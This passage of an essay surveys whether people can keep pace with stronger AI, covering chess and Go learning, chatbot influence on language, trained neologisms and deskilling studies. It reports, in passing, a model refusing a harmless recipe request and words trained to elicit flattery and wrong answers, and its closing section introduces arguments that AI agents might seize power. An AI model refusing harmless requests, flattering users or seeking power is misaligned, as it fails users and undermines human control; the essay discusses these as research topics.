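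The weakest assumption is that human ability, k, stays constant. In a model from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn by doing work themselves, forget in proportion to how much they delegate, and delegate more when AI is better than they are. A wider gap between AI and human ability can therefore make people learn less. People who have lost nearly all their skill relearn very slowly, even if they stop using AI.

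Employers may also have more influence over k than workers do. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm decides how much of the work to pass through its employees. Involving an employee who is worse than the AI lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. Firms need that skill less as AI becomes more reliable. Competition for staff can still lead them to involve employees more, because workers prefer jobs that teach them something valuable. How fast people learn from machines therefore depends partly on decisions about work.

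### Teams of people and chess engines

Chess is an example of people and machines improving together. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments should admit teams of people and computers, and organisers of "freestyle" tournaments later did so. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on such collaboration, the winners had the best methods for working together, rather than the best players or computers. This was good evidence for Licklider's idea that partners with different strengths can do better together than either can alone.

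Sceptics reply that the advantage was temporary, because engines became so strong that human partners stopped adding value. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move in one of every hundred positions, and that all mistakes are about equally harmful. A partner who never intervenes adds nothing, and one who corrects the bad move but also replaces two good moves with bad ones makes the team worse. As the engine improves, the partner has fewer mistakes to correct and must judge more accurately when to intervene.

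Research in other fields fits this explanation. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two did alone, especially when the AI alone outperformed the people. In a clinical trial, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* describes more mixed results from a study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which AI help improved the performance of some and worsened that of others.

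These findings do not show that partnership is useless. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed aim, so nobody has to tell a machine what to pursue. In research and business, someone still has to decide what is worth doing. But this gives people an advantage only while they are better at it than machines, and Licklider himself expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years".

Chess players have also kept learning from machines that no longer depend on human help. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, adopted strategies inspired by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. He could use its ideas without fully understanding why they worked. The learning model predicts much the same pattern, in which people improve because of the machines but remain well behind them.

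### How fast people can change

Another reply is that human biology changes too slowly to matter. Natural selection works over generations, whereas engineers can release a better model within months. This idea already appears in John W. Campbell's 1932 story *The Last Evolution*, which Taylor and Dorin discuss. In the story, the last two humans console themselves that machines will carry on evolution without needing thousands of years for each step.

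This does not answer Butler or Chiang, since neither relied on genes. People have transformed what they can do since the invention of writing, though their brains have stayed much the same. Vinge likewise observed that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, by imagining what would happen if they tried something.

The reply works better against the hope that tools will let people keep pace indefinitely. People in a human-machine team still read, speak and decide at roughly human speed. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", and his record of his own work suggests that once the clerical work is gone, their thinking becomes the bottleneck.

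One way round this would be to connect brains directly to computers. Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. But he expected that adding such a link while keeping the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder. He thought that simply inserting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not work, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection. Developing people in this way would take decades and require parents willing to let researchers try it on their children.

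People may also change for the worse. By the time he wrote *Erewhon*, Butler feared that machines would make everyone's powers so equal that natural selection would stop favouring the strong, and the human body would degenerate. In a later Campbell story, *The Machine* (1935), a thinking machine meets all the needs of a human-like people, who become less intelligent and unable to look after themselves. The machine leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it.

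### When the successors are people

If people keep up by joining themselves to machines so closely that the two improve together, machines will not surpass them, but the merger might fulfil Sutton's forecast of succession. Vinge's best hope was that people "would become their own successors". *Instrumental succession* treats the merger as already under way, because people have built language models out of human thought. It suggests that future hybrids might have almost any combination of traits.

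Augmentation is a real alternative to the future that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because a merger that people choose is not a takeover. But some people may choose it while others refuse or cannot afford it. Butler wrote in 1865 that if machines are limbs, the rich have far more limbs than the poor, and a person who can attach part of an ocean liner to himself is more highly organised than one who cannot. Chiang has a similar worry. He thinks most fears about technology are really fears of how capitalism will use it against people, Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

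Vinge hoped, at most, that people who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps while appearing to be in charge. He was also not sure that people who were altered would remain themselves. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he wondered what kinship it could still feel with the person it had once been.

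## How human language changes alongside machines

People find words for what machines do, and these words help them deal with the machines. When chatbots began to make fluent false statements, for example, people called these "hallucinations". A teacher can now warn a class about them in one sentence, and a customer can complain about one without explaining how a language model works. Forecasters who compare future machines with today's people tend to assume that human language will stay the same.

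Machines also change language more directly. People pick up words that chatbots use often, usually without noticing. This may make people more alike without making them more capable.

### Language as part of human ability

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart counted language among four means by which people extend their inborn abilities, along with artifacts such as pencils and computers, methods for solving problems, and the training people need to use the other three well. He wanted engineers to treat a person and these means as a single system, because changing one part makes new changes possible in the others. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied passages from earlier drafts. Its user could write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so the new tool would lead to a new method of writing.

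Engelbart used "language" to mean both the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Symbols help even someone who is thinking alone. A shepherd who can count 27 sheep has to remember only the number, not what each sheep looks like.

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis" that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect their language and their capacity for intellectual work. To explore it, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and more tiring. He inferred that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and produced fewer long, careful arguments.

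The brick example shows that a clumsy tool makes writing harder, but not that it changes which concepts people form. Engelbart also acknowledged the counter-argument that people will adapt their language when they often need a concept that is hard to express. He still thought English was unlikely to be the best aid to thinking, because it had changed far less since Shakespeare than daily life had. If he was right, computers could improve human thought partly by changing the language people think in.

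### Turing's prediction about words

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) rejected the idea of deciding whether machines can think by studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", since an opinion poll could then answer the question. He proposed a conversational test instead. He also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

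The prediction has only partly come true, and later than expected. Companies now sell "reasoning models" and few customers object to the name, but critics such as van Rooij and colleagues still contradict such talk. Claims that machines are conscious meet more resistance. In 2022, Google put the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he published his conversations with the chatbot LaMDA, which he believed was conscious.

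Turing's remark about polls implies that even if everyone came to say that machines think, this would not prove that they do. The word "think" might just have taken on a wider meaning. In *The Model Is The Message* (2022), an essay on the Lemoine affair, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas wanted more precise words instead. They argued that a machine might be intelligent without being sentient, and that "reality has outpaced the available language" for discussing such cases.

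### Chatbot words in human speech

Turing expected people to talk differently about machines, and researchers have since found that people also talk a little more like them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts, because people in an unscripted conversation cannot paste in a chatbot's text. After filtering out episodes that sounded scripted, they had 737,083 hours of English conversation. They identified the words ChatGPT favours, with "delve" at or near the top, by having its underlying models edit human-written texts and measuring which words became more common.

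They then used a synthetic control to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The control was a weighted average of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen to match the trend in "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the control, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The rise was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

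An experiment with 496 people suggests how this happens. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. However, the experiment covered only a few minutes, and people copy each other's words in conversation to a similar extent.

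Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Twenty words that language models overuse became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. The absolute numbers are small. "Delve," for example, rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few for the change to be statistically significant by itself. Anderson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences. However, conference speakers may read from scripts that a chatbot helped write.

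### Chatbot words in writing

That difficulty is worse for written language, because a rise in words that chatbots favor may only mean that chatbots are writing more of the text. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave an OpenAI model the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the originals. In 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the originals. Verbs with similar meanings were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

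Juzek then tracked how often each language's twenty most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. In eight languages, though, the overused words declined. Because the model favours similar concepts in unrelated languages, it could make languages more alike, as well as the people who write in each.

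Chatbots can also change what people say. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. However, participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

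Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study, where three models edited 86 student essays written before ChatGPT. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The models' edits also pushed the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' own revisions had been smaller and more varied. Writers who accept such edits without checking them may publish arguments they never meant to make.

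### Growing or only copying

These studies seem to support the view that people are passively becoming more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of writing at a conference on human-computer interaction, cites an experiment in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. If intelligence depends on combining different points of view, as Evans and colleagues think, this loss of variety could make a society less intelligent even though most of its members write better.

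This trend began before chatbots, though. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to guess an author's native language from academic writing in English scored 10 to 12 percentage points lower on text from after chatbots than on text from before neural machine translation. Most of the drop coincided with the arrival of neural machine translation around 2016, and the further drop after chatbots was not statistically significant. Writers may not miss some of the lost variety, if it consisted of mistakes they wanted to avoid.

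People also don't copy chatbots indefinitely. Yakura and colleagues found that use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. They suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a chatbot word. But newer OpenAI models also use "delve" less than people do, so speakers may have used it less because they were copying those models. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less mockery, have stayed more common.

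Whether this counts as growth depends on the word. Someone who says "delve" instead of "explore" has not acquired a new concept. But "prompt", which also became more common in the podcasts after 2022, did give people a word they needed for the instructions they had begun giving to chatbots. Most of these studies were unlikely to find this kind of growth because the researchers mainly tracked words that models overuse, not words for new things. The studies therefore provide good evidence of copying but little evidence of how common it is relative to growth.

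People and machines can also build a vocabulary together. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught people made-up names, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Fifteen people then played a game with Meta's Llama 3 model, taking turns to name a picture and to pick out the one the other had named. Another thirty people played in pairs, and copies of Llama played with each other. The names changed during the games, and all the groups ended up communicating reliably. The vocabularies people developed with Llama were closer to those of the human pairs than to those of the paired copies.

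In this game, people influenced the shared language more than the machine did, but the balance may be different outside the laboratory. The game rewarded both partners for being understood, and the researchers updated Llama's list of names after each turn. Commercial chatbots talk to many millions of people in much the same style, and no single user influences them as much as the players influenced Llama. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas worried about a future in which talking machines outnumber people by a hundred or even a hundred thousand to one, and human languages evolve partly outside human control.

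### Words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), a group at Google DeepMind, want people to coin the missing words deliberately. They start from the premise that people and machines sort the world into different concepts. For example, the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol surprised experts, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it, if there was one.

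Old words can also mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, to remind people that what the unit tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined. The word "hallucination" could mislead too, because it suggests that a chatbot sees things.

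Their method depends on how language models store words. A model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word w with its own embedding E, use it in requests x, and supply two answers to each request, a chosen answer y₁ that has the desired quality and a rejected answer y₂ that lacks it. Training then looks for the E that minimises

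average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

where the loss L is lower when the model favours y₁ over y₂. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.

In one demonstration, Google's model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. A new word for "varied" greatly improved its chances, and another new word made it much better at writing answers of a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words.

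A third word was meant to teach people which answers Gemma rates as good. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals had often scored lowest. However, the difference in scores was modest, with "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

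Hewitt and colleagues think a useful word must be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. The concept should also be just beyond what people already understand, so that they can learn it with help. Finally, the word should combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

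One objection is that people could describe any machine concept in ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this may be possible but would be as cumbersome as describing a house every time instead of saying "house". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) gives the objection some support. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry trained one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. Plain English instructions worked about as well as the first word and better than the second, scoring 6.9 out of 10 for child-friendliness against the word's 6.1. But people already have good words for both ideas, so new ones could add little in these cases.

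### A label or an understanding

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested how well models could explain the new words. The researchers trained a small version of Gemma on new words for seven concepts and asked it what each word meant. A larger model condensed the replies into a description. The researchers then replaced the new word with the description, or with a one-word synonym supplied by Gemma, and measured how much of the new word's effect remained. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

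| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average the descriptions worked almost as well as the words, so people can often learn from a model roughly what a new word does, but they can't rely on it. The description for frequent use of "like" mostly failed, although the word itself worked perfectly. The description for wrong answers worked too well, perhaps because it told the model to reply with random words or characters. A description can evidently produce a behaviour without describing it accurately.

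Some of the synonyms worked on the models even though they made no sense to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. People can use "lack" to shorten both models' answers, but nobody has explained why it works.

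The most useful new words may have the same problem. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which the stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a quality that few people could describe. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave Gemma five examples instead. But someone who uses the word still does not know what these answers have in common.

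In Engelbart's framework, a word is of little use without the methods and training that go with it, and the DeepMind group trained only the machine. People would need practice too, much as chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts by studying positions. One sign that people understood a new word would be their ability to predict its effect in a request nobody has tried. Until they can, the word gives them some control over the machine but little basis for judging or contesting what it does.

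Shared words could still help people learn from machines faster, which would raise k in the earlier learning model. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. People would then have to keep learning new concepts, which would be harder than coining words for them.

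## Whether people gain or lose skill beside stronger machines

People can study a machine that is better than they are, or they can let it do the work for them. Researchers have found gains in skill among professional Go players and chess grandmasters, who study machines but compete without them. They have found losses among school students, programmers and doctors who used AI to help with their work. The rate at which people learn from machines (k in the learning-gap model) therefore seems to depend on how they use the machines.

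### Learning from machines that play games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't know, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from human games and another AI program could learn it from examples. They turned each remaining pattern, or concept, into a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's own move as the solution.

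In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a safe square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop where a black pawn can attack it, then retreats it to the safe square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, and in one continuation White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. A grandmaster who had chosen the natural move called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

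Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The table shows the share of AlphaZero's moves that each player found. Each concept had four puzzles, so a player faced only 12 or 16 in each round, which gives the numbers in the last column.

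| Player | Before | After | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four improved, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so it is hard to tell how much the lessons helped. Some lessons failed. One player found the right move for a concept at first but missed it in the final round. Others often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a more familiar one.

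Evidence from real games is stronger. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, drawn from the first sixty moves of each game. The study used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

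The quality of human Go play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs followed in 2017. Familiar moves each improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. If these gains add up over the thirty moves a player makes in the first sixty, they total about 18 points against an opponent who has not improved.

Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar move before AlphaGo, and 0.09 points worse afterwards. The gap may have narrowed because players had learned from the programs which new ideas were worth trying.

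Memorising the programs' moves cannot alone explain the players' improvement. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed a similar improvement. Players also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. They responded better, too, when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

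Shin and colleagues compared play before and after the programs arrived but had no comparison group of professionals without access to them, so something else could have contributed. Still, a sudden improvement after 66 years of little change is hard to explain without the programs.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka that found training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, and the ratings of players at world-champion level stayed flat. But Elo measures skill relative to other players, so it can miss an improvement that all the top players share.

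### When the machine does the practice

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why a program's moves were good, whereas a student with a chatbot can get the answer without working out why it is right.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied this in a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a standard version of ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

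Students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggested that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems. The hints prevented most of the harm, but these students still did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI.

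The practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look like better teachers than they were. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned.

Adults with years of experience can lose out in the same way when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

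The programmers with AI averaged about half marks, and those without it about two thirds. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check code that AI has written. The programmers without AI made more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. AI also didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

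In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the comparison group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. About a quarter still did so in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings to make sure people complied.

Both trials were short and used models that are now old. Bastani and colleagues tested students after a few lessons, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after a session of at most 35 minutes. Newer AI agents can complete much longer tasks from a single instruction. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to cause a greater loss of skill, because a programmer who uses one does not even have to think about what to ask next.

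### Losing a skill already acquired

A doctor who has done hundreds of colonoscopies knows how to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such a system did without it. They compared 795 examinations done without AI before four Polish centres introduced it with 648 done without AI afterwards.

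Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. If the central estimate is right, doctors missed growths in some of the later patients that they would previously have found.

The study was observational, so the cause is uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and doctors' workloads or the choice of patients for AI could also have changed. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes results from Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" about the same kind of system. The Polish result therefore doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason to keep testing them without AI.

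In other jobs, people seem to have kept some of what they gained. Yao cites a study of a call centre where staff worked with an AI assistant. When the assistant stopped working, they still handled chats faster than before they had it. They had more experience by then, which might account for part of the improvement.

Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Autor and colleagues reported in 2026. AI improved the documents that lawyers drafted with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues think that some juniors had used AI to learn faster and others to avoid learning.

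Yao argues that losing skills matters because AI makes mistakes on tasks beyond its abilities, and people need expertise to notice them. The loss might not matter if AI were always available and never wrong. Losing that expertise could also reduce people's influence if nobody could then do the work or check it without the machine.

### Answers, explanations and unaided tests

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants at work and found six ways of using the assistant. The table gives the average time and quiz score for each.

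| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

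People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked without AI, or better. Asking only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than having the assistant write everything. But the groups were tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable, and might have scored well anyway.

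The trial in Turkey is better evidence that the tool's design matters, because students were randomly assigned to their chatbots. Yao cites two large randomised trials with similar results for smartphones in Chinese classrooms. Students did worse when they could use the phones freely and better when teachers guided the use. In both countries, the effect of the same basic technology depended on whether students did the thinking themselves.

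People can also stop thinking when they have a better tool. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that Yao describes, recruiters with a high-quality AI model deferred to it and stopped improving. This is some evidence for the earlier worry that people may learn less as machines surpass them.

Another difference is whether people must eventually work without the machine. Few offices require this. Chess players can train with engines but can't use them in tournaments, so a player who has only copied an engine's moves will play poorly there.

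Yao looked for this effect in competitive programming. From 2018 to 2025, he followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website where nobody enforces a ban on AI. Some of them also qualified for one of two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise competitors in person. He could not see who used AI, so he relied on indirect signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

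Among users who had not reached the supervised contests, those with stronger signs of AI use tended to progress more slowly after ChatGPT's release. The difference was about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached those contests, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Recent entrants to the university contest who shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to have higher team scores, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

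Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practice. If so, tests taken without AI identify people who have learned but do not necessarily cause anyone to learn. The signs of AI use are also ambiguous, because programmers solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. The change in how people practised did not coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

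### Understanding machine proofs

In the autumn of 2026, researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science had to learn from machines that had solved problems the researchers could not. Some did so quickly after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), written by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow two days after OpenAI's announcement, reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also improves what is known about how fast an ordinary computer can imitate one that always guesses correctly.

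A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. In a statement that Cook (2026) quotes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they credited the main ideas to themselves but said they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs. This resembles how Shen and Tamkin's more successful programmers worked, although nobody has tested what Mazor and Pass could have done without ChatGPT.

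Simplifying a proof takes understanding and gives other people something to learn from. It is also easier than making the original discovery, because researchers already know the result is true and have a proof of it.

People contributed less of the original thinking to a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method in November. They had verified, simplified and clarified the work, but wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated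 by AI".

The three could do this because they were already experts. Researchers have usually become experts partly by trying to solve problems themselves, so it is unclear whether students who mostly check and explain AI's solutions will learn as much. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, raised a related worry in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He expected AI to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further". His colleague Ramamohan Paturi was more hopeful, as he thought people could still shape the direction of research. He advised students to learn the new tools while developing their own judgement.

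People may need AI to read the proofs that AI writes. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for much of her career. In text messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's model Astra to state some of the central claims, and it assembled them from passages scattered throughout the paper. She also thought mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

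### When the reason to practise disappears

AI can also affect skill by weakening the communities in which people learn from one another. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that decomp.dev was closing. The site served hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years, and people could learn from one another as they worked. AI let hobbyists do much of it far faster, but according to the site's announcement, it also broke the community side of the hobby.

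Nobody measured the members' skills, so the closure is not evidence that any of them became worse programmers. They can still rebuild games by hand if they enjoy it. But a newcomer now has fewer people to learn from and less reason to start. Chess clubs have not closed in the same way, perhaps because chess players want to beat each other, whereas many of these hobbyists wanted the finished code.

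Something similar happened in operating theatres before generative AI. Yao cites Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery. The robots let an expert at a console do more of an operation alone, so trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Hospitals did not have to eliminate training for this to happen. Some trainees found other ways to learn.

### Learning is not the same as keeping pace

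Shin and colleagues judged every Go move against the same program, so the standard the players were approaching stayed fixed. In research mathematics, the machines are still improving. Seven weeks after OpenAI released its 372 results, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson reports that they released their proofs on the same day.

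If each result took one team about a month to work through, as Mazor and Pass's proof did, the 372 results would take that team about 31 years. Many teams can work at once, and AI can help them, so the field would need much less time. But no individual could follow more than a small part of the results, and more would arrive in the meantime.

People can become more capable by learning from stronger machines, as the Go professionals did. Four of the best chess players in the world also improved on puzzles about ideas AlphaZero had taught itself, finding 24 of the program's 52 moves after their lessons, up from 13. Such improvement isn't automatic, because the same machines also let people skip the effort that builds skill, and even those who make the effort may fall further behind the machines.

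## Whether greater ability leads to control

People could fall behind machines in ability without losing power to them. Carlsmith (2021) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Sutton's premise that the most intelligent things around inevitably gain power therefore needs an explanation of how they would gain it. Machines might seize power because it helps them achieve their goals, or people might gradually hand it over because machines do the work better.

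### Why many goals might lead to power

The argument that machines would try to seize power comes mainly from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They reasoned that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent, meaning a system that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals, usually does better if it survives, keeps its current goals, and has more money, knowledge and computing power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most of these are forms of power.

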